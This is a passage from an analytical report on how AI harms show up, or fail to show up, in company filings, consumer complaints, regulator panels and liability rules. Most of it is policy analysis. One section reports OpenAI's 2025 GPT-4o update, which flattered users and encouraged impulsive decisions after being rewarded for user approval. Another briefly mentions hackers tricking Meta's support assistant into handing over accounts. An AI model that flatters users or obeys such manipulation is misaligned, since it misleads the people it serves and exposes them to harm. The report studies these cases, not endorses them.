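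Neither annual report included a type of risk that matched the case of the Turkish news outlets that lost traffic after Google changed its search algorithms. Alphabet told investors that some uses of AI "may have broad effects on society", but that phrase doesn't refer to any particular harm.

Both incidents happened at the same company in the same month, so neither the company's size nor the year explains why the filings treated them differently. A chatbot that threatens people can drive away the company's users, whereas the outlets bore their lost revenue themselves. The outlets were identifiable organisations with measurable losses, so an identifiable victim is evidently not enough to get a harm into the filings unless that victim also has a legal claim against the company or some other way to put pressure on it.

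### How much the result depends on the method

A company that lists many AI risks will match some incidents by chance. To account for this, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within each year and repeated the comparison 1,000 times. Companies would have disclosed 54% of system failures and 29% of social system harms in advance by chance alone. They actually disclosed 62% and 1%.

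The gap also appears within individual companies. Alphabet had previously disclosed the relevant risk for 66% of its system failures and 0% of its social system harms. The figures were 60% and 0% at Microsoft, and 61% and 4% at Meta. Dating every incident by when a database recorded it, instead of when the harm began, lowers the share of incidents whose risk the company never disclosed only from 50% to 47%.

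The choice of categories matters more. The table shows the share of incidents that companies left out as the rule for matching incidents to filings becomes looser.

| What counts as a match | All incidents | System failures | Social system harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same one of 24 risk types | 50% | 33% | 98% |
| The same one of seven broad domains | 42% | 33% | 58% |
| Any AI harm at all | 26% | 20% | 33% |

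The gap between the last two columns shrinks from 65 percentage points to 25 and then to 13. Allmendinger and colleagues object that the broad domains give companies too much credit, because a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers would count as disclosing damage to public information in general. That objection is fair, but the direction of the gap is much more certain than its size.

Stricter matching would have made the companies look worse. In 89 of a sample of 94 incidents that counted as disclosed, the company's warning described the kind of harm that occurred, but almost half of those matches rested on a general sentence such as Microsoft's "AI algorithms may be flawed". But the study counted only passages that mention AI or a particular AI technique. It would miss a search company's warning to investors about competition law or false content if the warning didn't mention either.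 This could make social system harms look more neglected than they are.

AI models also did most of the sorting. Their labels agreed closely with a human coder's on 100 incidents and 100 passages, with scores of 0.92 and 0.89 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models that checked one another all came from the same developer, Anthropic, so they could make the same mistakes and still agree. A few mislabelled incidents would barely change a gap this wide, but they could matter for small categories, such as the 40 incidents of power centralisation.

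### Disclosure is growing, but rarely because of a company's own incidents

Companies have become much more forthcoming about risks. The share of incidents whose risk type they left out fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For incidents involving demeaning or discriminatory treatment of social groups, the share fell from 85% before 2024 to 3% since then. For social system harms, it fell only from 99% to 96%.

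Companies seem to have started disclosing AI risks when those risks were widely discussed, rather than in response to their own failures. Allmendinger and colleagues found 972 cases in which a company began to disclose a type of AI risk, and only 6% came within a year after a similar incident at that company. More than a quarter of the 972 came in the first three months of 2024, the first season of annual reports after a full year of ChatGPT.

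Companies that already warn of a risk seldom say more about it after an incident. Of the 845 incidents whose risk type companies disclosed both before and after, 45% were followed by no change to the relevant passage, and 44% by changes that added nothing about the risk. In April 2026, hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into giving them control of Instagram accounts. In its quarterly report at the end of that month, Meta said more about the security risks of AI agents but did not acknowledge that such an attack had already happened. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%.

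Companies also tend to describe themselves as the victim in their warnings. For 64% of disclosed incidents of unsafe or faulty AI, the matching passages mentioned only harm to the company, through liability, fines, lost revenue or a damaged reputation.

Such costs may be less common than the warnings suggest. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examined what followed 1,060 incidents in the AIAAIC Repository. The organisation responsible made some public statement in 51% of cases, but only 15% led to any remedy for those affected. Only 6% of cases involved compensation, and 4% involved the withdrawal of a product or feature. Journalists often don't hear about private settlements, so the true rate of compensation is probably higher. But it would have to be several times higher before companies were paying damages for most victims' losses.

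### What 200 large companies acknowledge in public

SEC filings exist to inform investors, so a company might discuss harm to outsiders elsewhere, such as in an ethics policy or a sustainability report. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri and colleagues searched more widely, collecting 539 public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. They counted a company as acknowledging a risk if it stated anywhere in these documents that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response. An AI model sorted the passages, and a human reviewer checked the result for every company and risk. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the work and reviewed its design, but did not influence the analysis.

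Among the largest 100 companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. Saeri and colleagues estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none, plus or minus eight percentage points. The largest 100 acknowledged an average of 2.9 of the 24 risks, and the largest 1,000 an average of 1.1. The table shows the five risks that companies named most often, followed by a selection of others.

| Risk | Largest 100 | Largest 1,000 (estimate) |
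|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 19% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 16% |
| Fraud and scams | 29% | 11% |
| Loss of privacy | 26% | 12% |
| Devaluation of human creativity | 25% | 11% |
| Environmental harm | 16% | 6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | under 1% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 3% | 3% |
| Competitive dynamics | 0% | 1% |
| Power centralisation | 0% | 0% |

Saeri and colleagues compared these figures with their expert panel's severity ratings and found a correlation of −0.16. A value close to 1 would mean that companies named the most severe risks most often, and a value close to 0 would mean no relationship. With only 23 risks to compare, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.54 and 0.28, so the data rule out a strong match but not a weak one.

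Weapons and cyberattacks were the main exception, rated as severe and also widely acknowledged. The category combines weapons of mass destruction with criminals using AI to break into a company's computers, so a bank that worries only about hackers counts as acknowledging the whole category.

Companies were more likely to acknowledge a risk if the experts considered their sector vulnerable to it. Each additional point on a five-point vulnerability scale was associated with a 7.4 percentage point increase in the chance that one of the 100 largest companies named the risk. But companies in sectors rated "extremely vulnerable" to a risk still left it out 77% of the time.

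Companies were no more likely to acknowledge a risk when experts considered them more responsible for it because of their role, such as developing or deploying AI. Of 13 developers of general-purpose AI among the largest 100 companies, 11 acknowledged discrimination but only two acknowledged misalignment, the danger that an AI system acts against human goals or values. Experts considered deployers most responsible for risks from several AI agents interacting, but only one of 96 deployers mentioned them.

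A company that ranked risks by its own expected losses would produce this pattern. It would name the risks to its sector, say little about harms to other people that it could prevent, and pay no particular attention to how severe a risk is for the world.

Other explanations could produce much of the same pattern:

- **Limited influence.** An oil company or a supermarket can do almost nothing about a race between AI developers, so it has little reason to mention one. This explains silence on some of the most severe risks, but not the AI developers' silence on misalignment.
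- **Fear of consequences.** A technology company that announced that its products might concentrate power could attract competition authorities. Its managers might discuss the subject often and never write about it in public.
- **Talkative technology companies.** The experts rated the information sector among the most vulnerable to most risks, and its companies also acknowledge more AI risks in general. Part of the link with vulnerability may only show that technology companies write more about AI.
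- **Little variation to detect.** Deployers' average responsibility scores ranged only from 3.7 to 4.7 out of 5, which makes any relationship with disclosure hard to see.

The documents don't show which of these matters most. Saeri and colleagues asked 173 companies to correct the record, and only 16 replied, so a careful company that publishes little may look the same as a careless one. Companies can also write about a risk at little expense. Of the largest 100 companies, 71 reported some mitigation and 68 acknowledged some risk, so at least three described safeguards without acknowledging any risk. Companies so rarely linked a safeguard to a particular risk that Saeri and colleagues gave up trying to match them. Their study therefore measures what companies are willing to name and, like the SEC comparison, doesn't show what they spend.

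### Why companies name discrimination more often than they mitigate it

Discrimination is the risk that large companies acknowledge most often, but "equity and fairness" ranked ninth of 15 in the McKinsey survey for both relevance and mitigation. Some of this contrast comes from comparing different companies. Among the world's 100 largest companies, 41% acknowledge discrimination as a risk. Across the largest 1,000, an estimated 19% do, slightly below the 22% of McKinsey's respondents who said they mitigate fairness risks, but the difference in ranking still needs explaining.

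The main reason is probably that disclosing a risk costs less than preventing it. In the spending model, the lender expected to lose $100,000 from unfair refusals and still spent nothing to prevent them. A sentence in an annual report costs almost nothing, so if the loss were large enough to interest investors, the lender would disclose it there and not change the system.

Warning investors about a risk may save a company money. US courts treat silence and misleading statements differently, and a company that has warned of biased results is harder to accuse of having hidden them. But the SEC has settled cases with Facebook and other companies that described a risk as hypothetical after it had already happened. These cases give a company a reason to word its warnings carefully, which is a separate task from testing its system.

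Convention also influences which risks companies name. Bias is a standard subject in published AI principles, so a company that copies the usual list will include it whether or not it has examined its own systems. Naming misalignment or mass unemployment would make the company stand out.

Reducing discrimination is also difficult. The lender would need to know which applicants belong to which group, decide what equal treatment means and perhaps accept less accurate scores. Some companies that do this work may report it as compliance. Victims of discrimination can sue, but most never learn that they have a claim. The lender may therefore face a small chance of an expensive lawsuit, which is worth mentioning to investors but gives the lender little reason to spend heavily on testing.

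### Why one survey found 8% and another 99%

Unlike the databases, surveys that ask companies about their own experience don't depend on the press, but their results differ widely. In the survey by McKinsey and the AI Index, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident, the same share in 2024 and 2025. In EY (2025), a survey of 975 senior executives, 99% reported financial losses from AI-related risks, and 64% put the losses above $1 million.

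The surveys measured different things. Stanford HAI used the OECD's definition of an incident, which counts harm to people, property or the environment, no matter who suffers it. EY counted losses to the company. Its respondents most often reported breaches of AI regulations (57%), setbacks to sustainability goals (55%) and biased outputs (53%). A company that used more electricity than planned and missed its own climate target could count in EY's figure even if nothing happened that it would call an incident. If the lender's system wrongly refused 200 people and nobody noticed, the refusals would meet the OECD definition but appear in neither survey.

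The samples also differ. EY surveyed only companies with revenue above $1 billion, which run more AI systems and have more chances to lose money, while McKinsey's respondents included many smaller organisations. Executives also tend to report more problems when shown a list than when asked whether they have had an "incident", a word that suggests something serious and perhaps reportable.

Neither figure is a good estimate of how often AI does harm. The 8% is probably too low, because organisations can report only the incidents they have detected and recognised as incidents. The 99% includes nearly every company surveyed, so it can't be used to tell careful companies from careless ones. EY's press release also gives conflicting dates for the fieldwork, August and September in one place and July and August in another.

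EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?* puts the average loss at $4.4 million, or $4.3 billion across the whole sample. That average is 0.44% of revenue for a company with revenue of $1 billion, and less for larger companies. Losses of that size could be real but immaterial to investors, which would reconcile EY's result with the estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 companies publicly name no AI risk.

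EY also found signs that executives don't know how to reduce the risks they face. Only 12% matched all five AI risks in a test with suitable controls, and chief risk officers did no better, at 11%. EY wrote the test and sells help with managing these risks, but if the result is even roughly right, some companies are losing money on risks they would pay to reduce. For those risks, better information could change what companies do without new fines or lawsuits.

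The number of recorded incidents per company may be rising too. Among organisations that reported any incidents in the McKinsey survey, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50% in a year, while the share that rated their own response as excellent fell from 28% to 18%. The latest figures come from about 40 organisations. The increase could mean that AI is failing more often or that companies are getting better at noticing failures.

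## What complaints and consumer panels can reveal

Complaints can reveal harms that journalists have not reported and a company's own tests have missed. But people complain only about harms they notice, and only if they can find somebody to complain to. Consumer panels advise a regulator or a company on behalf of the people affected, and can in principle point out harms that those people never notice.

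### From a refused loan to a budget decision

The imaginary lender's 200 wrongly refused applicants, all from one part of town, each receive a letter telling them about the refusal but not that it was a mistake. An applicant who has never missed a payment may suspect a mistake, while others assume the lender had its reasons. US lenders must disclose the key factors behind a refusal. But the US consumer organisation Consumer Reports argues in its *Comment Letter on Treasury RFI on AI in the Financial Sector* (2024) that lenders can't comply without knowing which factors drive their models' results. Even an accurate reason, such as a short credit history, wouldn't show an applicant how the lender treated similar people in other districts.

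Suppose a quarter of the 200 suspect a mistake and one in five of those complains to the lender, for a total of ten complaints. The lender also refuses 8,000 people for good reason, and 1% of them complain, adding another 80. If the lender then corrects its system and halves the wrong refusals, complaints fall from 90 to about 85, which could be chance. The total is therefore nearly useless as a measure of unfairness. The applicants' addresses are more informative, because all ten justified complaints come from the same part of town.

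A lender knows which system it used, so it can connect an applicant's complaint to that system even if she doesn't know that software scored her. An ombudsman or researcher can't do so unless she mentions AI or the lender discloses its use of AI.

Other affected parties drop out at different points. The table gives likely patterns, not survey results.

| Affected party | What they can see | Where the complaint probably stops |
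|---|---|---|
| Chatbot user who gets a wrong answer | The answer, and that an AI system wrote it | With the provider, as a thumbs-down or a support request |
| Refused loan applicant | The refusal, but not whether it was a mistake | Before she complains |
| Employee whose work AI software monitors | Perhaps a warning or a low rating | With a manager, who may have chosen the software |
| Person shown in a deepfake image | The image, often after other people have seen it | With the platform that hosts it, which may not know what system made it |
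| Artist whose pictures helped train a model | Usually nothing | Before the artist complains |

The last two people have no account with the provider, so they can't use its feedback button. Its customer service team may also have no procedure for answering them.

If the lender's reply doesn't satisfy the applicant, she can complain to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency that oversees consumer finance. According to WTOP's *Should you even bother making a complaint to the CFPB* (2026), the agency typically passes a complaint to the company, which often replies within 15 days. The complaint then enters a public database without the applicant's personal details.

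The CFPB sorts complaints by financial product and type of problem. A loan refusal caused by a faulty model therefore goes into the same category as one caused by a careless loan officer. For outsiders, practically the only sign that AI was involved was the narrative, the consumer's own description of what happened. In August 2026 the CFPB announced that it would stop publishing narratives.

A private complaint mainly informs the lender, so even one that leads staff straight to the fault may change nothing. Correcting the system would cost the lender $40,000 a year more than it saves, so unless a law forbids unfair refusals, the lender has no financial reason to do it. But if the complaints were public, and the correction also prevented more than $40,000 a year in lost business, the lender would make it.

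### Few complaints mention AI

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, keeps complaints in a database called Consumer Sentinel for law enforcement agencies to use. The database held about 200 complaints against major AI companies, according to records obtained for FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools*. ChatGPT alone had about 700 million weekly users in 2025, according to Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*, so there was less than one complaint for every three million users.

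Many of the complaints that FedScoop quotes came from paying customers who had hit usage limits or couldn't reach customer support. Others were more serious. One user said ChatGPT had recalled a name and school after confirming that it had deleted them, and another described a joke about sexual assault during a conversation about a child's death. A complaint in FedScoop's *Responsive Complaints* (2025) was about shared links that exposed private conversations. Another alleged harm to outsiders, saying the chatbot Grok had spread an antisemitic libel, but users wrote most of the published examples. FedScoop could not verify any of them, and some people had confused Elon Musk's company xAI with unrelated cryptocurrency services.

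The FTC uses complaints to choose what to investigate and to warn consumers about fraud, but it doesn't respond to each one. Its spokesperson did not say whether any AI company was under investigation.

The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service (2026), which settles customers' disputes with financial firms for free, told the FCA in February 2026 that it was receiving "very few complaints" about firms' use of AI, although about three-quarters of firms used it. This could be because AI seldom harms customers or because customers seldom know it was involved, and the Ombudsman's figures can't distinguish between the two. The second explanation is plausible, since in surveys Americans report encountering AI far less often than experts think they do.

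Some people who know that AI harmed them still can't take their complaint to the Ombudsman. It can't consider complaints about financial advice from an AI platform that the FCA doesn't regulate, so someone who loses money by following an unregulated chatbot's pension tip would have to seek redress elsewhere.

AI has affected the Ombudsman's work more through the way people write complaints. Based on a small early sample, the Ombudsman estimates that AI contributed to as many as 35% of replies to its initial assessments. It says AI can help people who struggle to express themselves in writing, but also produces long submissions citing laws and past decisions that don't exist. Some professional representatives sent about 200 pages in reply to a provisional decision of six to eight pages. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard, summarising a later FCA review, advises firms to prepare for more complaints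 of this kind and to avoid overlooking genuine harm among them. If AI makes complaining easier, more harmed people may complain, but staff may also take longer to find the serious cases.

### The CFPB's capacity

The CFPB received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, more than double the 3.2 million of 2024, according to Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026). It sent 5.9 million of them to companies. About 88% concerned credit reports, the records of past borrowing that lenders use to judge applicants. An error in such a record could make a lender's AI system produce a wrong result, but the complaint category doesn't show whether an AI system was involved.

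The agency lost resources while complaints doubled. A judge blocked a 2025 attempt to dismiss about 1,500 of its 1,700 staff, but The Journalist's Resource reports a later plan to cut the staff to 500. With 500 staff, the agency would have had about 13,000 complaints per employee in 2025, compared with 1,900 in 2024, when it had 1,700 staff. This is only a rough measure of the strain, because most employees do other work and software routes many complaints. Consumer Reports' *CFPB on “life support” one year after it was targeted for shutdown* reports that Congress cut the agency's funding nearly in half and that staff cuts have weakened its handling of complaints. Consumer Reports campaigns for a strong CFPB, but the funding cut is written into law.

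In June 2026 the CFPB announced changes to "restore integrity and utility" to its complaint process, which it considers weakened by abuse, inconsistent practices and sheer volume, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB announces major overhaul of consumer complaint system* (2026). Possible changes included compulsory two-factor authentication and a limit on complaints from one internet address. Critics quoted in National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt* feared that such steps would deter older and poorer people. For example, a limit meant to stop one person from filing hundreds of false disputes could also block residents of a shelter who share an internet address.

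A weaker CFPB also affects state attorneys general, the chief law officers of US states. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) describes the CFPB's complaint system as an early warning for them. They can sue companies themselves, as Florida's attorney general did with OpenAI in June 2026.

### When complaints became public, lenders changed

The best evidence that published complaints change companies' behaviour comes from mortgage lending. The CFPB began publishing complaint narratives in 2015. *Does the Disclosure of Consumer Complaints Reduce Racial Disparities* (Li, 2024) examines whether the banks concerned then treated minority borrowers more fairly.

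Li used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. Suppose banks whose complaints became public had rejected minority applicants eight percentage points more often than comparable white applicants, and the gap then fell to five. If the gap at other banks fell from eight points to seven, the estimated effect of publication would be two points, because one point of the three-point drop would probably have happened anyway.

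After the CFPB published consumers' complaint narratives about certain banks, racial gaps in interest rates, rejections and defaults all shrank at those banks. Li estimates that publication saved minority borrowers $102 million in interest and helped more than 14,000 minority households get loans each year. Applicants who are refused a loan can't pressure a lender by taking their business elsewhere, but other people's public complaints may have helped people in their position get loans.

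The estimate assumes that the two groups of banks would otherwise have changed in parallel. The CFPB supervises large banks, so any other change that affected only large banks in 2015 would distort the result. The comparison banks may also have reacted to publication. Public Citizen's *Study finds CFPB complaint database affects mortgage approval rates* describes research by Yiwei Dou and three co-authors on the database's first release of complaints about banks, in 2013. After that release, rival banks raised their mortgage approval rates more in places with many complaints about CFPB-supervised banks. If rivals also began to treat minority borrowers better after 2015, Li's comparison would understate the effect.

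Banks may have responded because they risked losing customers. Dou and Roh (2021), in *Public Disclosure and Consumer Financial Protection*, found that after the 2013 release of complaint data, mortgage applications fell more at banks with more local complaints. The drop was larger where consumers were more financially sophisticated, lenders competed harder, and complaints were more severe. Unusually high complaint numbers at a bank also returned to normal faster once the data were public. Dou and Roh interpret this as market discipline.

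Supervisors seem to have influenced banks' behavior too. Mazur (2022) found that banks with many complaints at the first release raised their mortgage approval rates relative to banks in the same county with few. The increase was largest in communities with poor access to financial services, and larger for banks under more regulatory scrutiny. If customers' choices were the only cause, the degree of scrutiny should have made little difference.

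Companies' handling of individual complaints also seems to depend on what they expect from the regulator. Public Citizen's *Study finds companies treated lower income and African American consumers who complained* summarises research that found complaints from low-income and African American areas were 30% less likely to end with the company paying money back. The quality of the complaints did not explain the gap, which barely existed under the Obama administration but grew substantially under the first Trump administration. The researchers attribute the growth partly to companies expecting a friendlier CFPB.

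None of these studies isolates AI. Publishing complaints also suits mortgages unusually well, because the loans are large, borrowers compare lenders, and official data record who receives them. A small personal lender or a company that screens job applicants might react less to published complaints. Still, the studies show that publication can change lending decisions as well as customer service.

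### The case against publishing complaints

The CFPB gave its reasons for ending the publication of complaint narratives on 14 August 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB ends publication of consumer complaint narratives and data visualizations* (2026), the agency considers the public benefit minimal, cannot verify the allegations, and believes that readers mistake them for official findings. It also says that complainants are not a representative sample of consumers, and it wants to avoid needless damage to companies' reputations. The law still requires the agency to keep the complaint database.

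Everyone who files a complaint is unhappy about something, so a database of complaints can't show what share of customers a bank treats badly. A large bank will receive more complaints than a small one even if it treats people better. Consumer Finance Monitor, which writes for the industry, says people sometimes complained about the wrong company.

But an unrepresentative sample can still show that a fault exists. Ten letters from one part of town can't measure the lender's error rate, but they are a good reason to test it. Dividing complaints by the number of customers corrects for a bank's size, and the agency could label allegations as unverified. The claim of minimal benefit is also hard to reconcile with Li's estimate. In a statement from the National Association of Consumer Advocates (2026), Mike Litt of the consumer group PIRG argued that companies fix problems because complaints are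 public, and said nearly six million people who complained had received some kind of relief. That number alone doesn't prove his point, since companies would have settled some of those complaints without publicity.

The two sides partly agree about how publication works. The damage to reputation that the CFPB wants to avoid also gives a company a reason to act. Publishing a false complaint punishes a company for harm it did not cause, while publishing a true one makes it face consequences it had left to the customer. Whether to publish depends on how common true and false complaints are, and nobody has verified enough of them to know.

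### When satisfied users are a bad sign

Satisfaction data can be misleading, though companies that collect it all day from millions of users may see little need for complaints as well. OpenAI found this in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after finishing its release. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

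OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a set of reward signals rates the model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so rewarding their approval probably made the model more agreeable.

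OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the sycophantic update. Automated test results were generally good, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, a small group of users tried the update while others kept the old version, and the group seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between their impression and the users' approval, and it released the update.

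Averages can hide rare harm even when people read them correctly. Suppose an update pleases most people but leads one user in 10,000 to make a serious mistake. A test on 5,000 people would probably include no such case. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 500 million, so the same rate would harm 50,000 people. Some of them might give the answer a thumbs-up because the damage comes later or falls on someone else, such as a relative the chatbot encouraged them to confront.

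Satisfaction scores include everyone who presses a button, but they record only how people feel at that moment. Complaints can describe what happened next, although they come from a small and untypical group. User feedback had helped cause the problem with OpenAI's release, but it was also among the early usage and internal signals that showed the company something was wrong within two days.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before release, and to treat behaviour such as sycophancy and deception as a reason to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It did not say how much such delays would cost. It responded within days because a vast number of its users could see the fault.

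Complaints aren't a neutral measure of harm either. When OpenAI later removed GPT-4o, people complained to the FTC about losing it. One described shaking uncontrollably and being unable to eat, and another said the replacement had much less empathy. A company that tried only to reduce complaints might keep a model that some users depended on too much. Someone has to judge which of these users the company harmed, and whether it did so by removing the model or by letting them become attached to it.

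### The UK's Financial Services Consumer Panel

A standing panel can study a harm that individual customers can't see. The UK's Financial Services Consumer Panel exists by law to represent consumers to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Its *Terms of Reference* allow it to commission research, ask the FCA for information and speak in public. The FCA must consult it on policies that affect consumers. But the Panel has no power over companies, so a lender would not have to answer its letters.

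The FCA does not have to answer every point the Panel makes either. The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* originally required the regulator to give written reasons whenever it disagreed with the Panel, much as a lender has to explain its refusals to applicants. The present rule, *Duty to consider representations made by the Panels*, requires the FCA to consider what the Panel says and to publish responses "from time to time", in whatever form it thinks fit.

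For its main work on AI, the Financial Services Consumer Panel commissioned a review of published research and interviews with eight experts in March 2023. It wanted to find out whether financial firms' use of data and algorithms was harming people because of characteristics such as ethnicity. Earlier work by the charity Citizens Advice had found that people of colour paid £250 a year more for car insurance than white people. *Potential bias in firms' use of consumer data* reports anecdotes and widespread concern but little firm evidence that algorithms were the direct cause of harm. The Panel argued that this lack of evidence was itself worrying, because firms' systems are too opaque for outsiders to examine and only the FCA could demand the data.

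Its six recommendations followed from that. The FCA should analyse firms' data to find out whether bias was harming consumers, and publish guidance based on the results. Firms should be able to show how they use personal data, tell consumers which data fields affect decisions about them, and name a person responsible for their algorithms. The FCA should also consider AI in all its work. A list of the data fields would help the refused applicant, because she could check them for mistakes.

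The FCA (2025), replying to its panels' annual reports for 2023/24, said it had published research into bias in machine learning and cited the Panel's study as a contribution to the debate. It did not address the six recommendations one by one. The FCA said it responds to the issues it considers important to the panels and the people they represent, so it decides which issues to answer.

The Financial Services Consumer Panel has continued to raise the subject. Its *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) says the Panel asked for clearer examples of good and poor practice in firms' use of AI, for senior managers to be accountable for AI-driven decisions, and for requirements to explain those decisions. The report lists 41 responses to consultations, many of them on cryptoassets, and none has AI in its title. This list understates the Panel's efforts, because much of its work takes place in meetings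 with FCA staff.

In July 2026 the FCA published *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)*, which looks at how AI could change consumer finance by 2030. None of its seven priority recommendations is specifically about measuring bias or showing consumers the data behind a decision. Two concern expanding the FCA's AI Lab and preparing for AI agents that carry out financial transactions. The FCA may still act on bias in other ways. There is no public evidence that any firm has changed its spending on AI because of the Panel.

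Consumer bodies can have more effect where the law requires a regulator to respond. The consumer group Which? can file a "super-complaint" about a whole market, and the FCA must publish a response within 90 days. Which? filed one on home and travel insurance in September 2025. According to Roberts, in *FCA publishes response to Which? super complaint*, the FCA then expanded its work on how insurers handle claims. That case did not involve AI, but Which? could use the same procedure to complain about unexplained loan refusals.

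### Could the regulator capture its own panel?

A panel is captured when it comes to serve the body it should challenge. The FCA appoints the Consumer Panel's members, supplies its secretariat, agrees its budget and controls much of its information. The Panel must also warn the FCA before raising a new consumer issue in public. Members who want another term could learn which criticisms are unwelcome and avoid making them.

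There are safeguards against the FCA capturing the Financial Services Consumer Panel. The FCA recruits members by open competition, and they normally serve no more than two three-year terms. It needs the Treasury's approval to appoint or dismiss the chair. The Panel's annual report goes to Parliament. The rule about advance warning applies to the FCA as well, and doesn't allow it to stop the Panel from publishing. The Panel's 2023 research criticised a gap in the evidence that only the FCA could fill, which a thoroughly captured panel would be unlikely to do. A weaker form of capture is harder to rule out, because the Panel considers the FCA's priorities when setting its own and so may give less attention to subjects the FCA has neglected.

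The Panel's members are also not typical consumers, since they include specialists in economics, regulation, debt collection and consumer law. The usual defence is that they represent consumers' interests, not their opinions, and that an untrained person would struggle to challenge a technical proposal. That is persuasive in disputes about facts, such as whether a model's errors fall mainly on one group, but less so in disputes about values, such as how much accuracy a lender should give up to make its decisions explainable. Expertise in debt collection doesn't qualify anyone to make that choice for other people.

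### Juries, company consultations and works councils

Other bodies differ in who chooses the members and in whether anyone has to act on what they say.

| Body | Who picks the members? | Who sets the agenda? | Must anyone answer? | Effect on AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Consumer Panel | The FCA | The Panel, with the FCA's priorities in mind | The FCA, selectively; companies need not | No documented change at firms |
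| Citizens' jury | Organisers, by random invitation and quotas | Whoever commissions it | Only if someone promises to | Seldom tracked |
| AI company's public consultation | The company or its partner | The company | No | Some changes to models' rules, none documented in budgets |
| German works council | Employees, by election | The council and the employer, within limits set by law | Yes, the employer | Experts, negotiation and sometimes delay |

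A citizens' jury is a small group of ordinary people who hear expert witnesses for several days and then make recommendations. In 2019 the UK's data protection regulator helped commission two English juries of 18 people each to consider how much accuracy to give up in an AI system so that people could understand its decisions. The jurors preferred accuracy for medical decisions, but gave explanations more weight in recruitment and criminal justice. The regulator drew on their views in its guidance on explaining AI decisions, but the guidance did not require any company to spend money.

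A group of 18 people is too small to represent a country precisely, and the organisers' choice of witnesses can influence the result. But random selection makes it harder for any interest group to pack the jury. Repeating the exercise with another group, as in this case, gives some idea of how much the answer depends on who is on the jury.

AI companies have also consulted the public themselves. In 2023 Anthropic and a nonprofit called the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results, and later added one principle from the exercise, on disability rights, to the rules for its commercial models. In 2025 OpenAI asked around 1,000 people in various countries to judge its models' answers, and changed parts of its published rules in response. Both companies chose the questions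 and decided which of the participants' views to adopt. Participants could influence how a chatbot talks, but had no say over how much the company spends on security or whether it delays a model.

German works councils are different because employees elect them and the law gives them a veto over some decisions. An employer needs the council's agreement before it introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair makes a binding decision. Since 2021 the law has also treated an outside expert as necessary when a council has to assess an AI system, and the employer pays for the expert.

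Suppose the lender operates in Germany and its screening system records how often each loan officer overrules the score. The works council objects, and the dispute would delay the system by three months and cost the lender $60,000. Removing the officers' names from the records costs $15,000, so the lender removes them, even if its managers still see no harm in keeping them. The council's veto adds a cost for the lender before anyone has been harmed.

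That power is narrow. In 2024 a labour court in Hamburg ruled that a works council could not stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts in a web browser, because the employer could not see the data and so could not use it to monitor them. Works councils also represent employees, whose interests may conflict with those of customers. Records showing which officer overruled the score could help an investigator find out who was refusing people unfairly, but the refused applicants would have no part in negotiating whether to keep those records.

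## How liability and insurance change what companies pay for

A German works council can make the lender pay for a safeguard before anyone is harmed. Liability, the legal duty to compensate people for harm, takes effect afterwards, but a company that expects to pay compensation has a reason to prevent the harm.

### How damages raise the internalised share

In the spending model, the lender would bear only 5% of the $10 million harm from months of unfair refusals, so it spends nothing on preventing them. Court-ordered damages increase its share. The table shows how its spending changes with the fraction of applicants' losses it expects to repay.

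| Applicants' losses repaid | Internalised share | Lender's spending | Chance of harm after spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | $0 | 20% |
| 6% | 11% | $76,000 | 9.3% |
| 47% | 50% | $230,000 | 2% |
| All | 100% | $300,000 | 1% |

The 6% in the second row comes from Xiao and colleagues, who found compensation in that share of AI incidents. The share of losses compensated may be different, but the row shows that even weak liability can matter. It cuts the expected harm from $2 million to about $935,000 because the lender was already close to spending money on prevention. If prevention were several times as expensive, the same damages would not change what the lender spends.

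Courts can in principle make up for victims who never sue. If only one victim in ten recovers compensation, awarding that victim ten times their loss costs the lender as much as compensating every victim once. US law on credit discrimination allows punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, but caps them at $10,000 in an individual suit and, in a class action, at $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less.

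### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Under negligence, a company pays for harm it causes only if it failed to take reasonable care, whereas under strict liability it pays however careful it was. Product liability applies to those who make or sell a defective product. The victim has to show a defect, even though this liability is often described as strict. In disputes about a product's design, many US courts ask whether a safer design was available at a reasonable cost, which is close to a negligence test.

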